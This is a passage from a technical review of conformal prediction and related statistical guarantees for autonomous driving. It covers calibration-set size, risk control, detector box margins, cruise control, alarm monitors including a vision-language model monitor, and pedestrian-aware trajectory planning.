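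Researchers often advertise that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this is true only on average over many recalibrations, which hospitals will not carry out. They consider this a serious mismatch between theory and practice. They trained a network to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images and calibrated it for 90% coverage many times, each time with a different small set. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave a true coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per set.

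The Beta distribution predicts almost the same figure. With ten examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. Its coverage falls below 85% only if all ten errors land in the lower 85% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The calculation is the same as for ten test drives without a failure.

Vovk (2012) had already addressed this criticism in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, by proving a calibration-conditional guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting threshold has a coverage of at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires a higher threshold. Developers with 199 drives who want 95% coverage with 95% confidence have to use the 195th smallest error as the threshold instead of the 190th. The chance that its true coverage is below 95% is 2.7%. For the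 194th smallest it would be 6.4%, which is above the 5% allowed.

The number of drives needed depends on the formula. Vovk also gives a simpler version that runs ordinary conformal prediction at a higher target, adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the desired coverage. With 199 drives, this adds 8.7 percentage points, which pushes a 95% target above 100% and makes the threshold infinite. For this target, the simpler version needs more than 600 drives, while the exact binomial calculation needs only 59, with the largest error as the threshold.

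Kladny and colleagues consider the calibration-conditional guarantee informative only for very large calibration sets. They are clearly right about ten images, where even setting the threshold at the largest of the ten errors guarantees only 74% coverage with 95% confidence. With a few hundred independent examples and a target of 95%, the guarantee is already usable, so the objection matters less for a company with a large fleet than for a hospital studying a rare disease. It still applies to driving in snow if the fleet has driven through only ten snowstorms.

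In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers want separate error bounds for parts of an aircraft on which they have little data. They propose a guarantee for the coverage of the single predictor in use and provide software that adjusts the usual calibration to meet it. As the calibration set grows, their result converges to the standard one.

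### No guarantee for one particular image

The guarantee does not apply to a particular image, whether it averages over calibration sets or holds for a fixed one. For example, if a tenth of the driving is at night, coverage of 99% by day and 59% at night averages 95%.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 95% for every single input, which is called input-conditional coverage. Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully achieve this for all distributions. A method that did achieve it would have to give infinitely long intervals for a quantity such as distance, with probability at least 95%, for practically every input that has no chance of repeating exactly. For labels, it would have to include each possible label in the set with probability at least 95%, so with ten possible labels the set would contain at least 9.5 of them on average.

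The reason is that camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a calibration set contains no other example of the image in question. Two worlds could be identical except for images extremely close to this one, with the car ahead 20 metres away in one and 200 metres away in the other. If the region around the image is small enough, both worlds will almost certainly produce the same calibration data. An interval that is valid in both must include both distances, and since the second distance could be anything, the interval has no upper limit.

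This is perhaps the sharpest contrast with a robustness proof, which does apply to one chosen photograph.

Additional assumptions can make input-conditional coverage possible. Vovk mentions a method that assumes a linear relationship with normally distributed errors, but this assumption is implausible for camera images. Without such assumptions, researchers can still measure how far a method is from input-conditional coverage, which is the purpose of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

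### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can guarantee coverage for groups of inputs if they define the groups before they look at the calibration errors. They sort the calibration examples into these groups, such as day and night, and compute a separate threshold from the errors in each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 95% by day and at least 95% at night. Vovk proved this for any such set of groups.

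The true label can also serve as the category. To decide whether "pedestrian" belongs in the prediction set, the software compares its score with a threshold computed only from pedestrians. Each class can then have its own error probability, which an overall guarantee would not allow. Developers might demand 99% coverage for pedestrians and accept 90% for litter bins.

Each category needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 examples for a 95% target. If 20 of the 199 calibration drives took place at night, the night threshold is the largest of those 20 errors. The marginal guarantee for night driving holds, but the chance that true night coverage is below 90% is 0.9²⁰, or about one in eight. With only 18 night drives, the threshold would be infinite. Dividing drives by two kinds of light, three kinds of weather and four ranges of speed makes 24 categories, each with the same minimum.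 Even then, the guarantee for a category such as "night, rain, low speed" is an average over everything that can happen in those conditions.

### Limiting the share of missed pedestrians

Coverage measures only whether each example is right or wrong, but many errors in driving are matters of degree, such as the share of pedestrians a detector misses during a drive. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to such errors.

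Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases. For a detector, a higher λ might mean accepting boxes with lower confidence. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on drive i, here the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses, and let B be the largest possible loss, here 1. The average loss over the n calibration drives is R̂(λ). Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ that satisfies

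(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next drive is then at most α. The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the worst possible loss on that drive. With 199 calibration drives and a limit of 5%, the calibration losses may total at most 9, so the detector may miss an average of about 4.5% of pedestrians on those drives. If each loss is 1 for an error above the threshold and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the 199 errors may exceed the threshold. The threshold is then the 190th smallest error again, so ordinary conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

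The proof compares the chosen setting with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 drives, including the next one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′ in practice, because the loss on the next drive isn't known yet. Since the drives are exchangeable, the next drive is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The procedure assigns the next drive the highest possible loss, so it never picks a setting below λ′. A higher setting is more cautious and cannot have a higher loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

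That last step requires a monotone loss, one that never rises as λ increases. The share of missed pedestrians meets this requirement, because accepting more boxes never loses a pedestrian already found. The theorem also assumes that the most cautious setting keeps the loss within α on every example. A classifier can meet this condition by listing every label, but a detector may not, because a pedestrian for whom the network proposes no box stays missed at every setting.

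Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a set of everyday photographs containing 80 kinds of objects, aiming to miss at most 10% of the kinds present in each image. They calibrated on 4,000 images, measured the result on another 1,000, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. They also tested it on finding growths in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and the same limit. There the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

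Some important errors, such as the share of a car's alarms that are false, are not monotone. Raising the confidence needed for an alarm usually lowers this share, but it can also remove two correct alarms and leave a false one, which raises the share. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed by example that when a loss is not monotone, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit the developers set. A simple repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but makes the system overcautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

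More recent work bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the excess depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when the developers add or remove one calibration example. If the change is at most β, the excess is at most β. For monotone losses, β is zero. For general losses between 0 and 1, with a finite grid of settings and one setting that is always safe, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also derives finite-sample bounds on the excess.

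### Approving settings one at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already handled arbitrary losses by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting λ, the hypothesis is that its true risk R(λ) is above α. The developers compute a p-value from the calibration data. If the hypothesis is true, a small p-value is unlikely, because the chance of getting a value of u or less is at most u. If the developers reject the hypothesis, they approve the setting.

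When the loss records only whether a failure occurred, the p-value can be the binomial probability of k or fewer failures at a failure rate of α. For other losses between 0 and 1, *Learn then Test* uses a formula that combines the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities.

Testing many settings raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The standard protection, the Bonferroni correction, tests each setting at δ divided by the number of settings. Fixed sequence testing uses the full level δ for each test. The developers choose the order of the settings before seeing the calibration data, normally from the most cautious to the least, and stop testing at the first setting that fails. They can therefore approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many settings are on the list.

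The following invented example uses 199 calibration drives and sets both α and δ to 5%. The developers listed 20 settings in advance, and the table shows the first four.

| Setting, from most cautious | Drives with a failure | p-value | Fixed order: passes at 0.05? | Bonferroni: passes at 0.0025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0024 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.027 | Yes | No |
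| 4 | 5 | 0.064 | No, stop | No |

Fixed sequence testing lets the developers use setting 3, whereas the Bonferroni correction would limit them to setting 2. A badly chosen order reduces performance but not safety. If an unsafe setting came first, the procedure would most likely stop immediately and approve nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting has a true risk of at most α. The developers may then choose any approved setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms, and may use the same data to choose it. Because the guarantee applies to the particular calibration set used, Kladny and colleagues exempt *Learn then Test* from their criticism. The method can also handle several settings and several kinds of error together. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to tune an object detector so that limits on missed objects, poorly fitting outlines and wrong label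 sets all held at once. However, it requires independent examples from one distribution, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeable ones. If conditions shift after calibration, both methods need to be modified.

### Related bounds from control and learning theory

Control engineers reached similar guarantees through scenario optimisation. An engineer draws n random scenarios, may discard the k most demanding, and looks for the best design that meets a requirement in all the rest. The theory then bounds the probability that the design fails in a new scenario. Suppose the design is a single number, the threshold C, which must be at least as large as the error in each scenario. The best design is the smallest such C, which equals the largest remaining error. If the nine largest of 199 errors are discarded, C is the 190th smallest error, as in conformal prediction.

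With one design variable and no scenarios discarded, the condition on n is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, the same as for test drives without a failure. Additional design variables require more data. A second one raises the requirement from 59 scenarios to 93, as one failed test drive would. A bound of this type would be useless for a network with millions of parameters, and the classical theory also covers only convex problems, in which any local optimum is the best solution overall. Conformal prediction avoids both difficulties by leaving the network fixed and adjusting a single number afterwards.

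PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error rate of a trained network whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution. The researcher fixes one distribution before seeing the data and then learns a second from the data. The bound loosens as the second moves further from the first. Researchers can train the network to make this bound small, without setting aside a calibration set. Conformal prediction instead gives an interval or set around each output of an ordinary network.

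These similarities have also led to mistakes. Lin and Bansal derived their safety figure for the three cars twice, once from scenario optimisation and once from conformal prediction. In the conformal version, they set the error level α to (k + 1)/(n + 1) after counting k unsafe positions. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, object that α must be fixed before anyone sees the data.

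Coppola and Mazo also object to using conformal prediction for plain failure rates. Suppose the score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The method then predicts either "no crash" or "crash or no crash", and the second prediction is always correct but uninformative. If the true crash rate is above the limit, the method still reaches its stated success rate by giving the second prediction often enough. An engineer who sees "no crash" therefore cannot conclude that crashes are rare. Coppola and Mazo recommend the ordinary binomial bound, which estimates the crash rate directly. Lin and Bansal's figure of 99.979% still holds, because the binomial bound gives the same number for a safe set fixed in advance.

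Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared a valid conformal bound with the binomial bound. The conformal bound has to hold for every possible number of failures at once, so they divided δ among all n + 1 possibilities. They tested both methods on a simulated oscillator, estimating the region that its state would reach, with δ set to one in a billion. With 1,500 test samples, the binomial method bounded the probability of leaving the region at 2.26% on average and the conformal method at 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.73% and 0.84%. They recommend the binomial method for measuring how often a finished predictor fails, and consider conformal prediction useful mainly when the predictor is poor and its region needs adjusting.

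## What can be guaranteed about what the car perceives and when it raises an alarm?

The reasoning used to calibrate the margin around a pedestrian's box can also determine how much error a cruise controller should allow for in a distance estimate, or when a monitor should warn that a planned manoeuvre is dangerous. Even a poor network can have such a guarantee, so its practical value depends on how oversized the boxes are and how many false alarms the monitor raises.

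### Widening the box

Some of the early work was on trains. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines and marked every visible signal by hand. They calibrated three detectors on 1,914 images, aiming for 90% coverage, and tested them on the other 1,500.

The method first pairs a predicted box with a real signal's box if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.3. As in the pedestrian example, the nonconformity score is the largest distance by which the signal sticks out of its predicted box, and a single margin widens the box on all four sides.

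An earlier method by de Grancey and colleagues gave each side of a box its own margin and a quarter of the permitted error. This is overcautious if boxes that are wrong on one side tend to be wrong on others too. With DiffusionDet, the best of the three detectors, separate margins covered 96% of the signals it detected and stretched each side of a box by a factor of roughly 1.88, while the single margin covered 92% with a factor of 1.53.

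Ries and colleagues recently tested a small detector, EfficientDet-d0, on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD and on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They compared a fixed margin with a scaled one, which grows with the network's estimate of its error. The table gives averages over 100 random splits, each with 80% of the predictions for calibration and 20% for testing.

| Data | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | IoU with true box, fixed | IoU with true box, scaled |
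|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The coverage exceeds the method's guarantee, even though it looks low. Ries and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the complete box. The boxes are also loose. An IoU of 46% means that a widened box containing the whole object has more than twice the object's area.

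Stricter guarantees need larger boxes. Ries and colleagues also used KITTI to test a version that allows for uncertainty about the object's class. Halving the permitted error rate per coordinate raised the guarantee for the box from 60% to 80%. With scaled margins, coverage rose from 76% to 88% and the IoU fell from 77% to 70%.

Learned nonconformity scores can also make the intervals narrower. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes a score that a network learns from 13 features of each box, such as its area and its distance from the edge of the image. This score narrowed the intervals from 102 to 51 pixels at 90% coverage.

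### Objects that never get a box

These margins cover only objects that the detector has found, so a detector that misses many objects can still need only small margins. In the railway study, YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, at 0.23 against 0.45 for DiffusionDet. Yet before any extra training on railway images, it needed the smallest margins, with a stretch of 1.35, because the few boxes it produced were accurate.

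Andéol and colleagues then calibrated on whole images, so that a missed signal counted as an error. YOLOv5m could no longer meet the target, however wide the margin, and neither could the third detector, DETR-ResNet50, because when a detector draws no box in an image, there is nothing to widen. After extra training, YOLOv5m did reach the target, but it had to stretch its boxes by a factor of 13 to cover 90% of the signals in an image on average. DiffusionDet needed a factor of 3.2 for the same guarantee, and 1.6 for a weaker one that covered 90% of the signals' area.

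A more direct remedy is to lower the confidence threshold, so that the detector keeps more boxes. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate this threshold, then choose a margin and a set of possible labels for the remaining boxes. The guarantee then covers missed objects, but nothing limits the number of false detections.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reproduced this method on 5,000 everyday photographs, using half for calibration. The overall error stayed within its 10% limit in all four versions they ran in full, but the label sets were often useless. The average set contained between 0.75 and 67 labels, depending on the version, and a box that could hold any of 67 kinds of object gives a planner very little information.

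They then measured what a limit on missed objects costs on the road. They took a detector trained on everyday photographs, YOLOv8x, and used conformal risk control to find a confidence threshold at which it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% in every group and produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image. (*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) asks a similar question about laser scanners, namely whether a performance target set in one condition still applies in another.)

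On images from BDD, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, when the guarantee allowed at most 20%. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within that limit, but with far more false detections, between 43 and 117 per image.

Even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, the detector missed 11 to 18% of the objects, so a limit on missed objects below that share would need a better detector or another sensor.

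Taylor and colleagues propose letting developers set the price directly. They choose λ, the number of false detections they would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping the box is cheaper when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ at 10, the software keeps every box with at least a 9% probability of being real. A second model estimates this probability from the detector's outputs, and its estimates can be wrong. In fog, 17% of the boxes it rated near 9% were real. The rule alone does not guarantee a limit on missed objects, and Taylor and colleagues had not yet added such a guarantee through conformal risk control.

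### From a distance estimate to the brakes

Adaptive cruise control depends on the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) presents a controller that estimates both using two cameras and allows for the error in its estimates.

Three neural networks each estimate the distance and the uncertainty of that estimate. The software combines their outputs into one distance μ and one uncertainty σ. Calibration on 10,000 simulated examples gives a multiplier q such that the true distance lies within qσ of μ with probability at least 1 − α.

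The software estimates relative speed by comparing the current distance with the previous one and correcting for the car's own acceleration. The speed estimate is within its error bound if both distance intervals contain the true distances. Each interval can miss with probability α, so distance and speed are both within bounds with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Next, the controller projects these bounds forward in time. Suppose each distance estimate is accurate to within 1 metre, both now and one second ago. The relative speed is then uncertain by up to 2 metres per second, so the distance is uncertain by up to 3 metres after one second, 5 after two and 7 after three. Li and colleagues call these widening ranges a conformal tube. The controller selects accelerations that keep the whole tube at least 10 metres from the car ahead.

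The probability of staying inside the tube remains 1 − 2α for all three seconds, because in this model all the uncertainty comes from the initial estimates. The model also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes hard, the true distance can leave the tube even though both camera estimates were correct. The controller limits this risk by replanning every tenth of a second, but the guarantee covers only a single plan, not the whole drive.

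Sometimes the tube is so wide that no acceleration keeps all of it safe. Li and colleagues therefore let the controller choose a large q when there is plenty of room and a smaller one in tight situations, and report the corresponding probability of safety. If even a tube of zero width would break the limits, the car brakes as hard as it can. The guarantee is weaker than the reported probability suggests, because the controller chooses q only after processing the new images, the same mistake that Coppola and Mazo found in Lin and Bansal's calculation.

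Li and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained and calibrated it on one map in clear midday weather, always behind the same model of car. The 80% intervals followed the true distance well in those conditions. The intervals widened at night, in heavy rain and when the researchers altered the images to mislead the networks. Wider intervals make the controller more cautious, but the calibration data contained no such images, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

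In the plotted test of the complete controller, the car starts too close to the one ahead and brakes hard. It is back at a safe distance after two seconds and then slows down when the other car does. The test shows that the method can work, but Li and colleagues do not report a collision rate over many runs. The cameras are also a serious limitation, because a car 20 metres or more ahead appears as little more than a dark pixel. Yet the car needs about 33 metres to stop from the controller's top speed of 20 metres per second, braking at its limit of 6 metres per second squared.

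### Alarms from a few dozen dangerous situations

A controller can work with a range of distances, but a warning system must either sound an alarm or stay silent. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, guarantee a limit on how often the system stays silent in a dangerous situation, then measure how often it sounds an alarm in a safe one.

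The warning system uses software that predicts where other road users will go. A situation counts as unsafe if another road user actually comes closer to the car than a set distance. The system has only the predicted distance, which may be wrong, so it has to learn from past cases how small that prediction must be to justify an alarm.

Calibration requires only situations that turned out to be unsafe. Suppose the developers have 29 of them, and the system stays silent only when the predicted distance is larger than in all 29. By the usual rank argument, the probability that it stays silent in a new unsafe situation is at most 1 in 30, or 3.3%, so it meets a 5% limit on missed alarms. Developers can seek out dangerous situations without weakening this guarantee, provided that the ones they find resemble those that drivers will meet.

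Luo and colleagues need only 29 examples, about half the 59 that the binomial test would require for the same limit, because their guarantee is marginal. With 29 examples, the true missed-alarm rate exceeds 5% for about 23% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for about 5%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet than to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision.

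The method was tested with an existing trajectory predictor on two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Lyft. The tests used only one trajectory from each 20- or 25-second scene, because trajectories from the same scene are related. Calibration used about 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The missed-alarm rate, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed within the theoretical bound. On nuScenes, well under 1% of safe situations set off an alarm.

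Luo and colleagues describe the variation between splits as very low, with a variance of 0.0014 on the Lyft data when the limit was 6%. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the limit, although some of it probably comes from the small number of unsafe situations in each test.

The low rate of false alarms depends on the predictor. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot arm that should warn when it is about to drop an object. With a good prediction of success and a 5% limit on missed alarms, the system raised false alarms in 11% of safe cases. They then replaced the prediction with random numbers. The missed-alarm rate still met every limit they tried, but the system raised alarms in 90 to 95% of safe cases.

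Too little data has a similar effect. For warning systems that only rank scores, Luo and colleagues proved that the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, where T is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the limit on the rate of missed alarms. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% limit on missed alarms, such a system has to sound an alarm in at least half of safe situations.

### A language model as safety monitor

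Distance is a crude measure of danger because a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out. A trajectory predictor may get this wrong or miss the pedestrian. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tried using vision-language models instead. These large networks take images and text as input and produce text, and they encode some general knowledge of how people and traffic behave.

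The monitor receives the front camera's view, with the planned path drawn on it, and a fixed question about whether the path is safe. Marques and colleagues tested two open models of about eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, without further training. The test drives came from CARLA and contained hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls across it. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

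The dataset had 40,455 frames from 90 drives in 30 scenarios. The researchers split the data by scenario, so none of the test scenarios were used to calibrate the monitor. This is a harder and more realistic test than a random split, which could put nearly identical frames in both sets. The test set had 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe and 12,832 safe.

Their calibration method works in four steps:

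1. They train a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it answers. The classifier estimates the probability that the path is unsafe, which they found more informative than the model's own answer.
2. They compress these internal states into a two-dimensional map, on which similar scenes should lie close together.
3. For a new frame, they compute a local threshold for each label, "safe" and "unsafe", giving more weight to the scores of nearby examples. The first three steps use 19,528 frames.
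4. They correct the thresholds with another 5,606 frames, again separately for each label. This step provides the conformal guarantee.

The method outputs a set that can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set contains "unsafe". Each label is calibrated separately because unsafe frames are rarer and harder to recognise. The method is designed to catch 90% of unsafe frames on average.

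The table compares the raw models with the full method and with versions of that method that lack one part. The last column follows from the rates and the number of frames of each kind.

| Version | Unsafe frames flagged, Qwen / Cosmos | Safe frames flagged, Qwen / Cosmos | Alarms that were correct, Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model's answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% | 75% / 80% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% | 25% / 28% |
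| Without local thresholds | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% | 35% / 34% |
| One correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% | 47% / 52% |
| Without the classifier | 99.2% / 99.6% | 95.6% / 99.0% | 17% / 16% |

The raw models' alarms were usually correct, but they missed most of the unsafe frames, and calibration reversed this pattern. With Qwen, the full method caught about 2,230 of the 2,489 unsafe frames but also flagged about 6,650 safe ones, so only a quarter of its alarms were correct. Raising an alarm on every frame would have been correct 16% of the time.

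The version without the classifier shows most clearly that a valid monitor can be useless. It comfortably exceeded its target of catching 90% of unsafe frames by flagging nearly every frame.

The theorem does not fully explain the 89.6% and 88.4% either. The version without local thresholds also corrects each label separately, so it should have caught about 90% of unsafe frames if the data were exchangeable, but it caught only about 80%. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios were new and that frames within each drive were correlated. The full method still came close to the target, but it raised far more false alarms. Without a comparison at equal detection rates, it is hard to tell whether local thresholds help the monitor distinguish unsafe frames from safe ones or simply make it more cautious.

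In about 65% of the full method's alarms, the set contained both "safe" and "unsafe". Marques and colleagues suggest that a car could respond differently to these ambiguous cases, for example by slowing down instead of making an emergency stop. Another option is to report a probability. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses recent camera images to predict how likely a small racing car is to stay on the track. Calibrated probabilities were easier to predict over long periods than a definite "safe" or "unsafe".

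False alarms would be an even greater problem on ordinary roads, where danger is much rarer than in these scenarios. Let π be the share of situations that are unsafe, D the share of those that the monitor catches, and F the share of safe situations that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In the test, 16% of frames were unsafe (π = 16%). If only one frame in a thousand were unsafe and Qwen's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 580 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 51.8% to about 0.09% while it still caught 89.6% of unsafe frames. If every alarm triggered the brakes at the current false-alarm rate, the car would barely be able to drive, and its developers would be tempted to delay or suppress the response, as Uber's developers did with the one-second rule in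 Tempe.

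## What can be guaranteed about a planned trajectory?

The monitors described so far assess a path after the planner has chosen it. A planner can also use calibrated errors while choosing a path, by avoiding every place a pedestrian might plausibly reach. The cruise controller by Li and colleagues did something similar for one car ahead, under the assumption that the car would keep a constant speed. Pedestrians turn, stop and start, so a planner needs a learned predictor for them. The calibration then has to cover that predictor's errors at many future moments at once.

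### Circles around pedestrians

The standard construction comes from Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. It has five steps:

1. A neural network takes the pedestrians' recent positions and predicts where each of them will be at each of the next T time steps.
2. The developers run the network on calibration scenes and measure the distance between the predicted and true positions at each step. If a scene contains several pedestrians, they can take the largest distance.
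3. For each step τ, conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius C_τ.
4. On the road, the planner draws a circle of radius C_τ around each predicted position and looks for a path that stays a set safety distance outside every circle.
5. The car drives the first step of that path, observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

A collision at any step counts, so the circles must hold at all steps together. If R_τ is the prediction error at step τ, the planner needs

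P(R_τ ≤ C_τ for every τ from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

Lindemann and colleagues split the permitted error probability α evenly over the T steps and calibrate each circle at α/T. The alternative is to score each scene by its largest error over all T steps. If the largest error is below a threshold, so are all the others, and the usual rank argument applies to the scene as a whole. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both results in a few lines.

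With 199 calibration scenes, ten steps of half a second and an α of 5%, an error budget split evenly across the steps gives each one 0.5%. The rank is then ⌈200 × 0.995⌉ = 199, so each radius is the largest error seen at that step. An eleventh step would raise the rank to 200, more than the number of calibration scenes, and make the circles infinite. With one score per scene, the rank is 190 for any number of steps.

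To compare the sizes, suppose that a forecast's error grows from E after one step to τE after τ steps. Suppose also that the 190th smallest E is 0.2 metres and the largest is 0.35 metres.

| Method | Radius after 0.5 s | Radius after 5 s | Chance that a new scene breaks out of the circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget of 0.5% per step | 0.35 m | 3.5 m | 0.5% |
| Largest error over time | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 5% |
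| Largest error over time, each divided by τ | 0.2 m | 2.0 m | 5% |

The error budget is ten times stricter than necessary in this example, because a scene that goes wrong at one step goes wrong at all ten. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance of a breakout would be about 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, and the budget would be only slightly stricter than necessary. With the plain maximum, the last step sets the radius for the first step too, because it always has the largest error, and dividing each error by τ fixes this.

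Real errors do not grow so regularly, so in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) learn a weight for each step. They use some of the calibration scenes to find the weights and the rest to set the threshold. In a test on simulated pedestrians, with 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and a target of 95%, their circles contained the true positions at every step in 95.6% of scenes, against 99.5% for the error budget. Their circles were also much smaller. The gain was smaller for forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, probably because very large errors were rarer.

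In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) subtract an offset from each step's error instead of multiplying it by a weight. In four tests, their regions were 14 to 17% smaller on average than those of Cleaveland and colleagues. In one test, the optimisation took about a tenth of a second instead of more than two and a half hours.

Neither the budget nor the maximum covers the moments between two steps. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers them with one more assumption, a known limit on how fast the road user can move. If positions are recorded every half second, no moment is more than a quarter of a second from a recording. A pedestrian who never exceeds 2 metres per second is therefore always within half a metre of the nearest recorded position, and the method includes this allowance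 in the scores before calibration.

### From a good forecast to a safe distance

Simple geometry connects the circles to collision avoidance. Let s be the safety distance. The planner keeps the car at least s + C_τ from the predicted position, and the pedestrian is within C_τ of that position. By the triangle inequality,

distance to the pedestrian ≥ (s + C_τ) − C_τ = s.

The car therefore keeps its safety distance at all T steps with probability at least 1 − α. When it replans at every step, it drives only the first step of each plan, so the proof uses only the T one-step-ahead forecasts. The larger circles further ahead affect which path the planner picks, but the proof does not rely on them.

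The proof assumes that the planner finds a path that satisfies every constraint each time it plans. If the circles block the road, no such path exists, and the theorem does not cover what the car does instead. Even braking may be unsafe if a lorry is close behind. Lindemann and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the pedestrians' positions do not change too much from one step to the next.

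Later planners have kept this assumption. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which adapts the circles to new conditions, still requires a feasible plan at every step, as does *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025), by Yang, Lee and Han. To save computing time, their planner uses faster predictors for low-risk obstacles and ignores those with a negligible estimated risk. The faster predictors need larger circles, which leave fewer feasible plans, and the guarantee does not cover the obstacles that the planner ignores. Like Lindemann and colleagues, Yang and colleagues assume that the car's movements do not affect what other road users do, whereas *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates as their behaviour changes.

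Feasibility is a serious concern because the circles can be very large. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated a predictor that assumes every road user keeps its speed and heading. They used samples of 1,000 from 49,787 recorded trajectories in the nuScenes driving data. For 90% coverage six seconds ahead, the circle needed a radius of 24 metres, which would block most city streets, although a more accurate predictor would need a smaller one.

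Lindemann and colleagues tested their construction in two simulations. In the first, they calibrated on 2,000 scenes with three pedestrians and aimed for 95% coverage over 20 steps. The circles contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test scenes (99.6%), which again shows how conservative an error budget is.

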